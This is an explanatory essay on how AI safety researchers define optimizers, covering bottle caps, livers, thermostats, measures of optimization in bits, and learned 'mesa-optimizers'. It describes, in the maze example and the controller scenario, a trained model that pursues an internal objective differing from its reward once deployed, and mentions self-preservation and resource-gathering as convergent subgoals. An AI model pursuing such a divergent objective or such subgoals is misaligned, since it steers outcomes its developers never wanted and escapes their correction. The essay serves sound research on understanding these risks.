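# Optimized systems and optimizing systems: bottle caps, thermostats and basins of attraction

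## Why the word "optimizer" needs a definition

In engineering, optimization means making something as good as possible by a chosen measure, such as the number of nails a factory makes for a given cost. Researchers in AI safety use the word more broadly. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, describes it in *Optimization* as steering the future into a smaller region of all the ways things could be. An optimizer is then whatever does the steering, but researchers disagree about which things count. The group acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know optimization when they see it.

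In 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave a practical reason for wanting a definition. Suppose a programmer wants a controller, a neural network that takes in a percept (such as a camera image) and returns an action. She trains it by deep reinforcement learning, which tries the network out in some environment and adjusts it to get more reward. She knows that this training is optimization, but not that the resulting controller also optimizes, choosing actions that score well on some internal metric. During training, that metric matches the reward so closely that she notices no problem. After she deploys the controller, the metric and the reward may diverge, and the controller may then steer the world toward outcomes she never wanted.

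*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of a system that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the system may go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects. Its performance in the training mazes doesn't show which it will do. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a "mesa-optimizer" (a learned optimizer), and the training process that produced it the "base optimizer". One of their two main safety concerns is the same as Filan's, that a powerful optimization procedure might arise inside a system whose programmers never intended one. They wrote that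 the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, which pass through layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 4 and 1 passes on 1. If it receives 2 and 3, the sum is −2, so it passes on 0. The numbers the units pass on are called activations, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

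Nobody writes the weights by hand. The programmer chooses a measure of error, the loss, and a procedure that looks for weights with a low loss. The usual procedure is gradient descent, and Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, shows how it works on a single number. To find the square root of two, take the function f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Guess x = 1. The slope of f at x is 4x(x² − 2), which at the guess comes to −4, so f falls as x grows. Move x a little in the downhill direction by the rule

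new x = x − (step size) × (slope at x)

and with a step size of 0.001 the guess becomes 1.004, then about 1.008, and so on until it settles at 1.41421..., where the slope is zero. Training a network follows the same rule, with the loss in place of f and all the weights in place of x. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, shifts every weight a little the other way, and repeats this a great many times. (In reinforcement learning the aim is to climb towards more reward, so the sign flips.)

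Every trained network is therefore an optimized system, meaning that some process shaped it because of an effect it has. This follows from the network's history alone and leaves open what the network does when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which its makers or its training gave it, from its goal, which it pursues by its own workings if it pursues anything. All AI systems have a purpose in this sense, but a given system may not have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that evolution selected, whereas humans also plan, and so do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding not to have children, even though the latter prevents the reproduction that evolution selects for.

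### States, trajectories and basins

Some proposed definitions use terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a fixed rule. A ball rolling with friction in a valley is enough to introduce these terms.

The ball's state space can be drawn as a graph with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, so that each point is one complete state of the ball. When the ball is released on the left-hand slope, its point on the graph moves right as the ball rolls and up as it gains speed, comes down again as the ball climbs the far side, and drops below the horizontal axis when the ball rolls back. Friction makes each swing smaller than the last, so the point spirals inwards until the ball is at rest at the bottom of the valley. The path the point traces is the ball's trajectory, and the state where it ends is an attractor,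 a state (or set of states) towards which the system tends from many starting points. The starting points that lead to that attractor make up its basin of attraction. A ball placed beyond the ridge is in some other basin, or in none.

The square-root program also has basins of attraction. Its state is the current guess. Positive guesses converge to the square root of two, unless they are so large that one step overshoots, and negative guesses converge to minus the square root of two.

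The analyst has to choose the state space, and there is more than one choice for a neural network. During training, the state is the setting of all the weights, and gradient descent traces a trajectory through the space of possible settings. Once the network is finished, the weights are fixed, and the changing state consists of the activations and whatever part of the world the network's outputs affect. We can't infer that the finished network steers anything from a wide basin in the space of weights, because that basin describes only the training process.

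### The test cases

Arguments about the word keep returning to the same few objects.

- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, often very well. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, describes it as having no meaningful sensors or actuators, an actuator being a part through which a device acts on its surroundings.
- A liver clears waste products from the blood, makes proteins and supplies chemicals for digestion. Its owner could not earn a living without it.
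- A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a set temperature and switches the heating to close the gap.
- A ball in a valley rolls until it comes to rest at the bottom.
- A tree grows towards its full size, and goes on doing so after someone lops off a branch.
- A chess program examines a very large number of possible moves, evaluates them and plays the one that comes out best.
- An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and puts out a label, such as "cat".

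Almost everyone agrees that the chess program is an optimizer and the bottle cap is not, but the definitions differ on the objects in between. Filan used the bottle cap, an example he got from Demski, and the liver to argue against definitions based on results.

### What a definition is wanted for

A definition of "optimizer" that includes bottle caps doesn't help Filan's programmer. A bottle cap is an optimized system that does its job, and so is every successful product of training, so she would know in advance that any such product qualifies. A definition can easily include everything by accident. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can describe any object, even a brick, as maximizing an objective that assigns 1 to exactly what the object does and 0 to anything else. Shimi (2021), in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, similarly argues that the category "goal-directed"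 is useless if every policy (every rule for choosing actions) qualifies.

A definition has to include the clear cases, some of which are not very good optimizers. An average chess player tries to win but often loses. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is very strong, but as Shimi notes, it does not play perfectly, and probably nobody has built a perfect player for any task too big to solve by listing all the possibilities. A definition that required the best possible action would exclude nearly everything people care about. Filan also wants to include well-understood systems. He can follow every step of UCB, a simple algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, and it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm.

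Filan cares most about being able to check whether a system optimizes. He wants a definition partly to help people avoid running systems that do, so a programmer should be able to tell from the algorithm before she runs it. This is harder for a neural network than for ordinary source code. A network's code may be a short recipe for multiplying and adding, much the same whether the network sorts pictures or makes plans, and the difference lies in the weights. Large language models typically have billions of weights, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call "unfathomable to the engineer". Dovetail treats defining optimization and detecting it as separate problems. A formal definition could settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving anyone a practical way to find out, so the group is also looking for approximate methods that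 work on real systems. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed the kind of definition he had asked for.

Safety researchers took up the word because of their concern with danger. In Dovetail's view, the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to strongly optimize its environment. Not all optimization is dangerous, though. The ball in the valley is harmless, and even for agents, according to *Agents are dangerous*, the risk depends on what the agent can do and how closely its values match human ones. Shimi asks for a looser connection between optimization and danger. The category should contain every system that could develop convergent subgoals, which are aims such as self-preservation or gathering resources that are useful for almost any further goal, even though many of these systems may never develop them.

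It is hard to get all of this from one definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through options. This definition excludes the bottle cap, and one can in principle check it by inspecting the algorithm. Demski objects that it also excludes much more powerful things, which steer by sensing and correcting and never compare options. He compares a plant to a very complex thermostat, and a learned system of that type might pursue the wrong thing very effectively without ever having planned to. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they write that their underlying worry is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that they are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

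Widening the definition to include the plant also has drawbacks. Flint's definition, which is based on basins of attraction, also covers the ball in the valley. Dovetail accepts the same result for attractors generally and uses a second word, "agent", for the more interesting cases, so "optimizer" no longer identifies what is dangerous. It also becomes harder to check whether something is an optimizer. Demski observes that what matters about a controller is how effective it is, whatever goes on inside it. That depends partly on its surroundings, so the programmer cannot determine it from the weights alone.

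### Optimizers as whatever one best predicts that way

An optimizer could be defined as a system whose behaviour nobody can usefully predict by working through its mechanism, but which becomes predictable if we assume that it comes close to maximizing some objective. By this definition, a strong chess player is an optimizer and a bottle cap is not, since we can predict the cap's behaviour perfectly well by treating it as a rigid object of a certain shape.

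Filan rejects this definition because it fails for anyone who, like the programmer in his scenario, has the source code and can compute what the system will do. That person can predict the system mechanically, so by the definition it stops being an optimizer, although nothing about it has changed.

The objection depends on the clause about mechanical prediction, and some versions of the idea omit that clause. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a decision as goal-directed, with respect to some objective, to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes that objective predicts it well. Their example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if it always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese. Knowing how the mouse's brain works would not lower the score. Rajcic and Søgaard object that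 a mouse heading for the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and its movements in one maze fit all three. They conclude that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system itself. That seems right about the mouse in a single maze. More mazes would rule out some of the candidate goals, but hardly all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essays supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, accepts that optimization depends on a viewpoint. The LessWrong forum's page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes optimization as a way of looking at a process that is useful when it makes the outcome easier to predict. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that is in principle knowable in even more detail than a rolling ball. It is still much easier to predict that Stockfish will win than to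 predict its next move. For a ball on a complicated mountainside, however, we can use the local slope to predict where it will get stuck, and we would predict wrongly if we assumed it would take a good route to the bottom.

This answers Filan's objection as stated. The programmer can use the code to compute every move, but that amounts to running the program, and a forecast that saves her from doing so is still useful. This answer helps less with her actual problem. "It will win" is a good forecast for Stockfish because everyone knows what Stockfish is for. She does not know what metric her controller steers by, and the natural guess, that the metric is the reward, fits everything she saw in training whether or not it is true.

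## Judging by results: outcomes better than a baseline

The most direct way to look for an optimizer is to compare how things turn out with it and without it. In 2018 Filan stated this idea as a definition in order to argue against it. Under this definition, a system optimizes an objective function (a rule that scores each outcome) to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would in a baseline case, where the system doesn't exist or does something random instead. Filan had in mind definitions by Yudkowsky and the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, but both differ from Filan's summary in ways that matter for his counterexamples.

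### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky gave his version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to measure how large the space of outcomes is. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened and divides by the total number of outcomes. A small fraction means the process hit a small target. The fractions are often extremely small, so he takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal and calls the result optimization power, measured in bits. Each additional bit means the target is half as large. A process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target of 2/8, or 1/4, and scores 2 bits.

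Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. If they are not, we can use their probabilities under the baseline:

bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

If the process can end in more than one way, we average the bits over the possible endings. (Dovetail, in *Optimization*, reserves "optimization power" for the amount of optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Here "bits" always means the total.)

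Suppose the water in an open bottle consists of ten parcels, each with an even chance of evaporating or spilling within a month. A cap keeps all ten in. Without it, the probability of that outcome is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, so the cap scores 10 bits. Now suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a one-degree band, and that without it the temperature would be equally likely to fall anywhere in a 32-degree range. The baseline probability of landing in the band is 1/32, so the thermostat scores 5 bits, half as many as the cap.

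The ranking depends heavily on how we set up the example. If we divide the water into twenty parcels, the cap scores 20 bits, but if the parcels stay or leave together, as they do when a bottle tips over, it scores 1. If we read the thermometer every hour and draw the baseline temperature afresh each time, the thermostat scores 5 bits an hour and overtakes the cap in the third hour. Bits add up across independent events, which one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay found odd. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, its score rises to 6, although the machine is no better than before.

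Other commenters pointed out that a small target need not be hard to hit. Only two strings of ten million binary digits alternate perfectly, so a few lines of code that print one of them score 9,999,999 bits. A program that composes a good song in the same number of digits scores fewer, because many more strings would make good songs. Conversely, an AI that cares only about keeping a certain coin from landing heads can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky replied that the first example is about impressiveness, which depends on what humans find easy, and that he would build a measure of impressiveness out of the simpler idea of optimization. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small a target is, but it also means that we can't use the number of bits to judge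 how capable a system is or how worried to be about it.

An outcome that would take a million random tries to match counts as 19.9 bits, but *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has specified what a random try is. If it means arranging the atoms in a kitchen at random, hardly any try would produce a bottle of water, with or without a cap.

### Oesterheld's version

Oesterheld wanted to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a physical world in which nobody has labelled the agents. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), he works with cellular automata, which are collections of cells whose states change step by step under a fixed rule. A person in such a world would be a pattern of cells, so before we can add up preferences, we have to say which patterns have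 preferences and what those preferences are.

He suggests starting as one would with a strange organism, by putting it in different environments and seeing what it does to them. If it raises the value of some utility function (a numerical scale of how good outcomes are) in environment after environment, perhaps it has that preference. But almost any object raises entropy, roughly the disorder of its surroundings, and we don't conclude that objects want entropy, because it would have risen without them. Oesterheld captures this with Bayes' theorem:

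P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the structure and u is a candidate utility function. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would pick s. It is high if s serves u well, and lower if many other structures would serve u equally well, since the chooser might then have picked one of those. These alternative structures are the baseline. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before looking at s, and Oesterheld suggests making it smaller for more complicated goals. Without P(u), the best candidate for any object's goal might be one tailor-made for that object.

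To give the formula a meaning, Oesterheld equates the hypothesis that u is the structure's goal with the hypothesis that whoever chose the structure wanted to maximize u. He does so because a purely physical world contains no hidden "true intention" for the probability to describe, whereas an imaginary chooser gives us something to calculate. But this removes the distinction between an optimizer and an optimized system. Someone who wants water to stay in a bottle is quite likely to choose a bottle cap, so by this standard the cap is a good candidate for having that goal itself.

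### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's first counterexample, which Demski came up with in conversation, is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. If the lid were missing or loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. With the lid on, the water stays in much more reliably, so by the definition the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan says the lid is just a rigid object, designed by some optimizer that wanted the water to stay there, and is not itself optimizing.

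Yudkowsky's full account does not have this problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he adds that we should treat something as an optimizer only if there is no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. Optimization is the better explanation when we can interfere with a system so much that we can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A bottle cap has almost no steps to predict. Yudkowsky also calls a Toyota Corolla "optimized" because it is useful for somebody's ends, and that description fits a bottle cap well.

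Filan accepts that this condition excludes the cap, but he is uncomfortable with it. A system that falls short of the best result in complicated ways might be easiest to predict from its source code, and he thinks such a system should still count as an optimizer. So he offers a second counterexample that has no simple description.

Filan's liver is a complicated physical system. If it were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Suppose he would have a 1 in 1000 chance of having as much money at the end of the year without a working liver. The liver then scores about 10 bits for his bank balance, the same as the cap scored for the water. It even appears close to the best possible liver for the purpose. Given how the rest of his body works, Filan finds it hard to imagine anything it could do that would make him much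 richer. Yet it seems wrong to him to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, and more accurate to list the chemical jobs it does in his body.

The definition wrongly counts the cap as an optimizer. The liver may well be one, and Filan allows that it "sort of optimises" some aspects of his digestion, but the definition also assigns it a goal it doesn't have. By the same reasoning, it would have the goal of getting his blog posts written, or of anything else he can do only while alive. Assigning the wrong goal would be a serious mistake for the programmer with the neural-network controller. Her controller earned a lot of reward in training, and a random network would not have, so by this definition it optimizes reward. She was worried that it might be optimizing something else that happened to produce reward.

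### Replies to the counterexamples

One commenter on Filan's post was surprised that nobody had mentioned the obvious fact that optimizers produced both caps and livers. The commenter proposed keeping the test but changing the conclusion drawn from it. If an objective is met much better because a system exists, the system is "downstream" from an optimizer of that objective, as a cap is downstream from someone who wanted to keep water in bottles.

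Filan agreed that this was important but answered that the test would make the Earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. There would be no hotels without a crust, but nobody made it in order to have hotels. The test would also make his liver downstream from an optimizer of his income, when natural selection actually shaped it. The commenter then added that the optimizer must really be among the system's causes, which excludes the crust. However, we can now apply the test only if we already know which of a thing's causes are optimizers and what they optimize, so it can't define "optimizer". It works better as an account of optimized systems.

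Yudkowsky's essay contains a weaker version of the same idea, that an improbably good outcome is strong evidence that some optimization process produced it. Ten dry months next to a full bottle are then evidence that the bottle had a designer. But the number of bits alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that if we know any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one.

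Another reply to Filan argued that the liver is better called a health optimizer, because its effects on his bank account all pass through its effects on his health. But its effects on his health also pass through particular chemical reactions, and if we always prefer the nearest effect, then every object optimizes exactly the physical effects it has, which is the same problem as the brick from Hubinger and colleagues. The commenter therefore wanted to balance nearness against simplicity, and to measure simplicity by what the person describing the liver already knows. Most people find "it keeps you healthy" simpler than a list of the liver's chemical jobs, but a doctor would find the list simple too, so the liver's goal would depend on who is describing it. This approach also doesn't help with the bottle cap, which acts on the water directly.

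Another suggestion was to compare results across many situations. A superintelligent bottle cap with arms and a factory, whose only goal is to stay on its bottle, would score the same 10 bits as an ordinary cap during a quiet month on a shelf. The two would differ only if someone tried to unscrew them. Comparing across situations seems promising, but it no longer compares what happens with the cap to what happens without it. It is closer to Flint's approach, which depends on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

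### An optimizer that makes no difference

All of these counterexamples pass the test but should fail it. Filan later described the opposite case, a real optimizer that fails the test, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted it from a type of thought experiment in moral philosophy, named after Harry Frankfurt and meant as a counterexample to the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In one example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible for it.

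In Filan's version, he is playing Go. He imagines what would happen after various moves and plays the ones that make him more likely to win, and he is fairly good at it. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over and play even better if Filan starts to play very badly, dies or vanishes. So removing Filan, or rearranging his parts at random, would make his side more likely to win.

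The formula gives a strange result here, because it implies that Filan is mainly optimizing to lose. Suppose Filan would win 70% of games against this opponent and Shin would win 99%. The baseline probability of a win is then 0.99, so each of Filan's wins earns only about 0.014 bits. If we score him on the goal of losing instead, each loss earns −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. He loses 30% of the time, so he averages about 2 bits a game.

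The same thing can happen without any people. If we add a second thermostat that switches on only when the first one fails, we can remove either one and the room will stay in its one-degree band. Each therefore scores zero, although together they score 5 bits and the first thermostat does exactly what it did before we added the second.

A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* questioned whether the Go example succeeds. If Filan's real goal is for his side to win, he falls short of it by not handing over to Shin. If he has another goal, such as winning by himself or having fun, we should score him on that. To stop people from inventing a goal to fit any behaviour, the commenter would require goals to be simple, an approach that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy has worked out mathematically.

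This reply has some force, but "winning by himself" is an awkward goal for this kind of test. If Filan is absent, he can't win by himself, so the baseline probability is zero and the score is infinite. The same would be true of anything that achieves its goal "by itself", including a bottle cap. The commenter also saw a problem in Filan not knowing that Shin is there, since someone can optimize hard and still be mistaken about the effects. In the commenter's example, a woman has lived all her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly, and if we looked only at results, we would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. To get this right, we would have to average over all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence.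 If we weight those worlds by our own expectations, anyone with different expectations will look foolish, but to weight them by hers, we have to find out what she believes, which we can't learn from results alone.

### Choosing the baseline

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel rewrite Yudkowsky's measure with an explicit "default distribution", which gives the probability of each outcome if we do nothing or take some default action. The discussion below the post uses the example of a room-tidying robot. Its owner estimates that without the robot, the room would have a 1 in 2048 chance of being tidy. The robot tidies the room, so it scores 11 bits.

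Some commenters disliked the dependence on somebody's beliefs. If we learned everything about the robot, they argued, its success would no longer surprise us, and it would seem to stop being an optimizer. The robot example partly answers this, because its 11 bits come from beliefs about the room without the robot, and learning how the robot works doesn't change those. Anyone who would rather not rely on an imagined situation can set up the same mess twice and put the robot in only once. This works for robots and bottle caps, which are easy to remove, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a system optimizes before she runs it.

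One of the commenters who disliked the dependence on beliefs also thought that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. It takes little effort to get a taco in Berkeley and a lot to get one in a desert. We can represent this by giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert, but to choose that probability we must already know how hard it is to get one there. Demski makes a related complaint about controllers, for which he sees no objective baseline.

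### Taking account of how much better

Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, reaching the middle one counts for the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that used utilities, so that the size of the gap between outcomes would matter.

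This is hard because utilities have no natural zero or unit. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, and they still represent the same preferences. A measure of optimization shouldn't change when we do this. One idea in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is to measure every utility relative to the worst outcome, and to replace the baseline probability in the formula with the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But the result depends on which outcomes we list. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best one counts as 0.58 bits of optimization. If we add a fourth outcome worth −1000 that has no chance of happening, reaching the best one counts as 1.58 bits.

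John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had found a different connection between utility and bits. Suppose we have a code for describing states of the world, with short descriptions for some states and long ones for others. Pushing the world into states with short descriptions is then a kind of optimization, and Wentworth showed that it is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For any utility function u on a finite set of states, we can define a probability distribution in which each state x has a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). An ideal code for that distribution describes x in a number of bits equal to

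constant − u(x)

so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. If a tidy room is worth 3 and an untidy one 0, the tidy room's description is 3 bits shorter.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* confirms the equivalence but argues that it doesn't give a useful measure of optimization. If we double the utilities to 6 and 0, which represents the same preference for tidiness, the robot achieves 6 bits instead of 3. These "bits" are the original units of utility renamed, and they don't depend on how likely the room was to be tidy anyway.

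MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed six properties they wanted a measure to have. The score should change smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change. It should stay the same if we rescale the utilities, or shift them all by a constant. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. If an action is a gamble between two others, its score should be the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. They proved that any measure with all six properties is just expected utility, with the zero set at the baseline and some choice of unit. One example is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This measure has all six properties but adds no information beyond the utilities themselves.

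Yudkowsky's bits avoid this result because they lack some of the properties. Take three outcomes that are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

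Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging condition. His proposal takes a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal, and scores the action by the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. Unnecessary disturbance therefore doesn't raise the score. For the measure, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another. With an extra term for actions that make things worse, this score has the other five properties. However, it doesn't rank the bottle cap any lower. The divergence is infinite when something that was possible becomes impossible, so a perfect cap, which makes it impossible for any water to leave, would have an infinite score.

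### Random choices as the baseline

Another option is to keep the system in place and compare what it does with what it would do if it chose at random. MacDermott and colleagues use this baseline in their measure of goal-directedness. Suppose the mouse in their example can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They construct a family of models of a cheese-seeking mouse, from completely random to perfectly reliable, and find the one that best predicts this mouse. From that model's accuracy, they subtract the accuracy of predicting left or right at random. The mouse scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, or exactly one bit.

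Because the method fits the mouse's reliability to the data, the score is the same whether the cheese is worth 1 or 2. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The score ignores direction, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score for cheese as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by a plus or minus sign would fix this. In Filan's Go game, however, the sign would be wrong, because his good moves keep Shin away from the board and so make a win less likely.

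With this baseline, the bottle cap's score depends on how the analyst defines its options. The highest possible score for a decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so if she counts only one thing the cap can do, it scores log 1, which is 0. If she describes the cap as choosing between holding on and letting go, it scores one bit, because it always holds on.

The method above needs a goal to test, or a family of possible goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of drawing a policy at random. One is to pick a random action for every state. With four actions and ten states, there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, each with a chance of about one in a million. The other is to draw a random reward function and use a policy that is best for it. Policies that turn up much more often with the second method look like the product of some goal, even if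 we don't know which. However, nobody can go through all the possible reward functions, and a tiny change in one of them can change the best policy completely.

The liver remains a problem for measures of this kind. Unlike the bottle cap, it can respond to the state of the blood in many ways, and it responds in the ways that keep its owner alive. Modeling the liver as maximizing its owner's health would predict this behavior well, but so would modeling it as maximizing his bank balance, because both goals normally require the same chemistry. Filan suggested that a better theory of optimization should involve the internal details of the algorithm a system runs.

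## Judging by inner workings: search over options

Filan looks inside the system because he sees agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, as he wrote in a review of his own post. On this view, two controllers could earn the same reward in training even if only one is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues likewise wrote in 2019 that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and they used the bottle cap as an example.

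### The 2019 definition

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things, looking for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The system must therefore have a space of options, search through it, and contain the objective by which it judges them.

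| | Space of options | Search | Explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None | None | None |
| Image classifier | The labels, perhaps | One pass through the network, then the highest score wins | Doubtful |
| Tree-search planner | Sequences of moves | Builds many sequences and compares them | The rule for evaluating positions |
| Gradient descent | Settings of the weights | Moves from one setting to a slightly better one | The loss |

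The cap fails all three conditions because only its designer did any searching, while the planner clearly meets them. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its neural network, and suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that wasn't designed to have one.

The paper also counts gradient descent as an optimizer, although it searches only in a weak sense. It holds one setting of the weights at a time, calculates the slope and moves, without ever comparing two settings to see which is better. Filan calls gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step improves the objective a bit. If that is enough, "search" has to include gradual improvement as well as comparison.

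Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. But many classifiers score every label and report the one with the highest score, and one could call the labels the options and the scores the objective. This seems a stretch, because the network does nearly all its computation before it compares the scores, and it never computes what would happen if it answered "cat". Still, the definition doesn't specify how much of the computation has to be search.

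Hubinger defended the emphasis on structure in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. He argued that a model that searches for ways to meet an objective and a model made of heuristics (rules of thumb) can behave identically throughout training and then very differently in a new situation. He also wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. He found that question hard to approach without saying what an optimizer looks like inside, because training favours some inner structures over others even when they produce the same behaviour.

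### Mesa-objectives and behavioral objectives

A learned optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion its algorithm uses to choose between possible outputs. Its behavioral objective is the one it appears to optimize, judging by what it does. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective more precisely as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. This technique infers from a system's behavior a reward function that would explain it.

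In the maze example, suppose the trained system predicts where each route leads and picks one that ends at something red. Reaching red things is then its mesa-objective, even though the programmer rewarded it for reaching doors. The reward influenced which system training produced, but the finished system's choices depend only on its own workings. When the doors turn blue, we should expect it to keep looking for red things, and an observer who watched it in enough new mazes would conclude that reaching red things was its behavioral objective too.

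A bottle cap has no mesa-objective, but like the brick, it has a trivial behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. It meets this objective perfectly in every situation, so knowing the objective doesn't help us predict anything.

Some systems have an informative behavioral objective but may have no mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. They looked as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they were mostly a "grab bag of heuristics", which gradient descent had selected because they led to wins, and that they contained little search and no coherent objective. When Filan suggested the thermostat as another example, Hubinger said that it does seem to be trying to stabilize the temperature. He wasn't sure "behavioral objective" was the right term for something so simple,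 but decided it probably was.

If Hubinger's guess about OpenAI Five is right, a system can pursue a coherent objective without searching. That would confirm one of the doubts in the 2019 paper's footnote, that search may not be necessary. A route planner illustrates the other doubt, that search may not be sufficient. It searches whenever someone requests a route, but users enter different destinations, so together its searches don't push the world in any particular direction.

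The mesa-objective can be hard to identify even when the code is open to inspection. Filan described a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" finds the minimum. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although the names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of the one named in the code. To identify an "explicit" objective, then, we have to know how the rest of the system uses the part that looks like an objective.

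### Solving without searching

Suppose a theatre sells 100 − p tickets when it charges p dollars, so that its revenue is p(100 − p). One program computes the revenue at every whole-dollar price from 0 to 100 and keeps the best. A second program uses gradient ascent. The slope of the revenue at price p is 100 − 2p, so it repeats the rule

new p = p + (step size) × (100 − 2p)

With a step size of 0.01 and a first guess of 10, it moves to 10.80, then 11.58, and gets within a cent of 50 after about 400 steps. A third program uses algebra: it solves 100 − 2p = 0, because the slope must be zero at the best price, and prints 50.

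All three programs give the same answer, and a textbook on optimization could include all of them. The third program may well contain the revenue formula explicitly, since it needs the formula to find the slope. But it never computes any price except the one it prints, so by the 2019 definition it isn't an optimizer.

Now change the step size in the second program to 0.5. The rule becomes

new p = p + 0.5 × (100 − 2p) = p + 50 − p = 50

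and the program reaches the best price in one step, whatever its first guess was. The guess has cancelled out. A programmer who tidied up this line of code would be left with the third program's answer and nothing to search through. Gradient ascent is supposed to count as search, so we would have to say that a change of step size, or a simplification of the code, turned an optimizer into something else.

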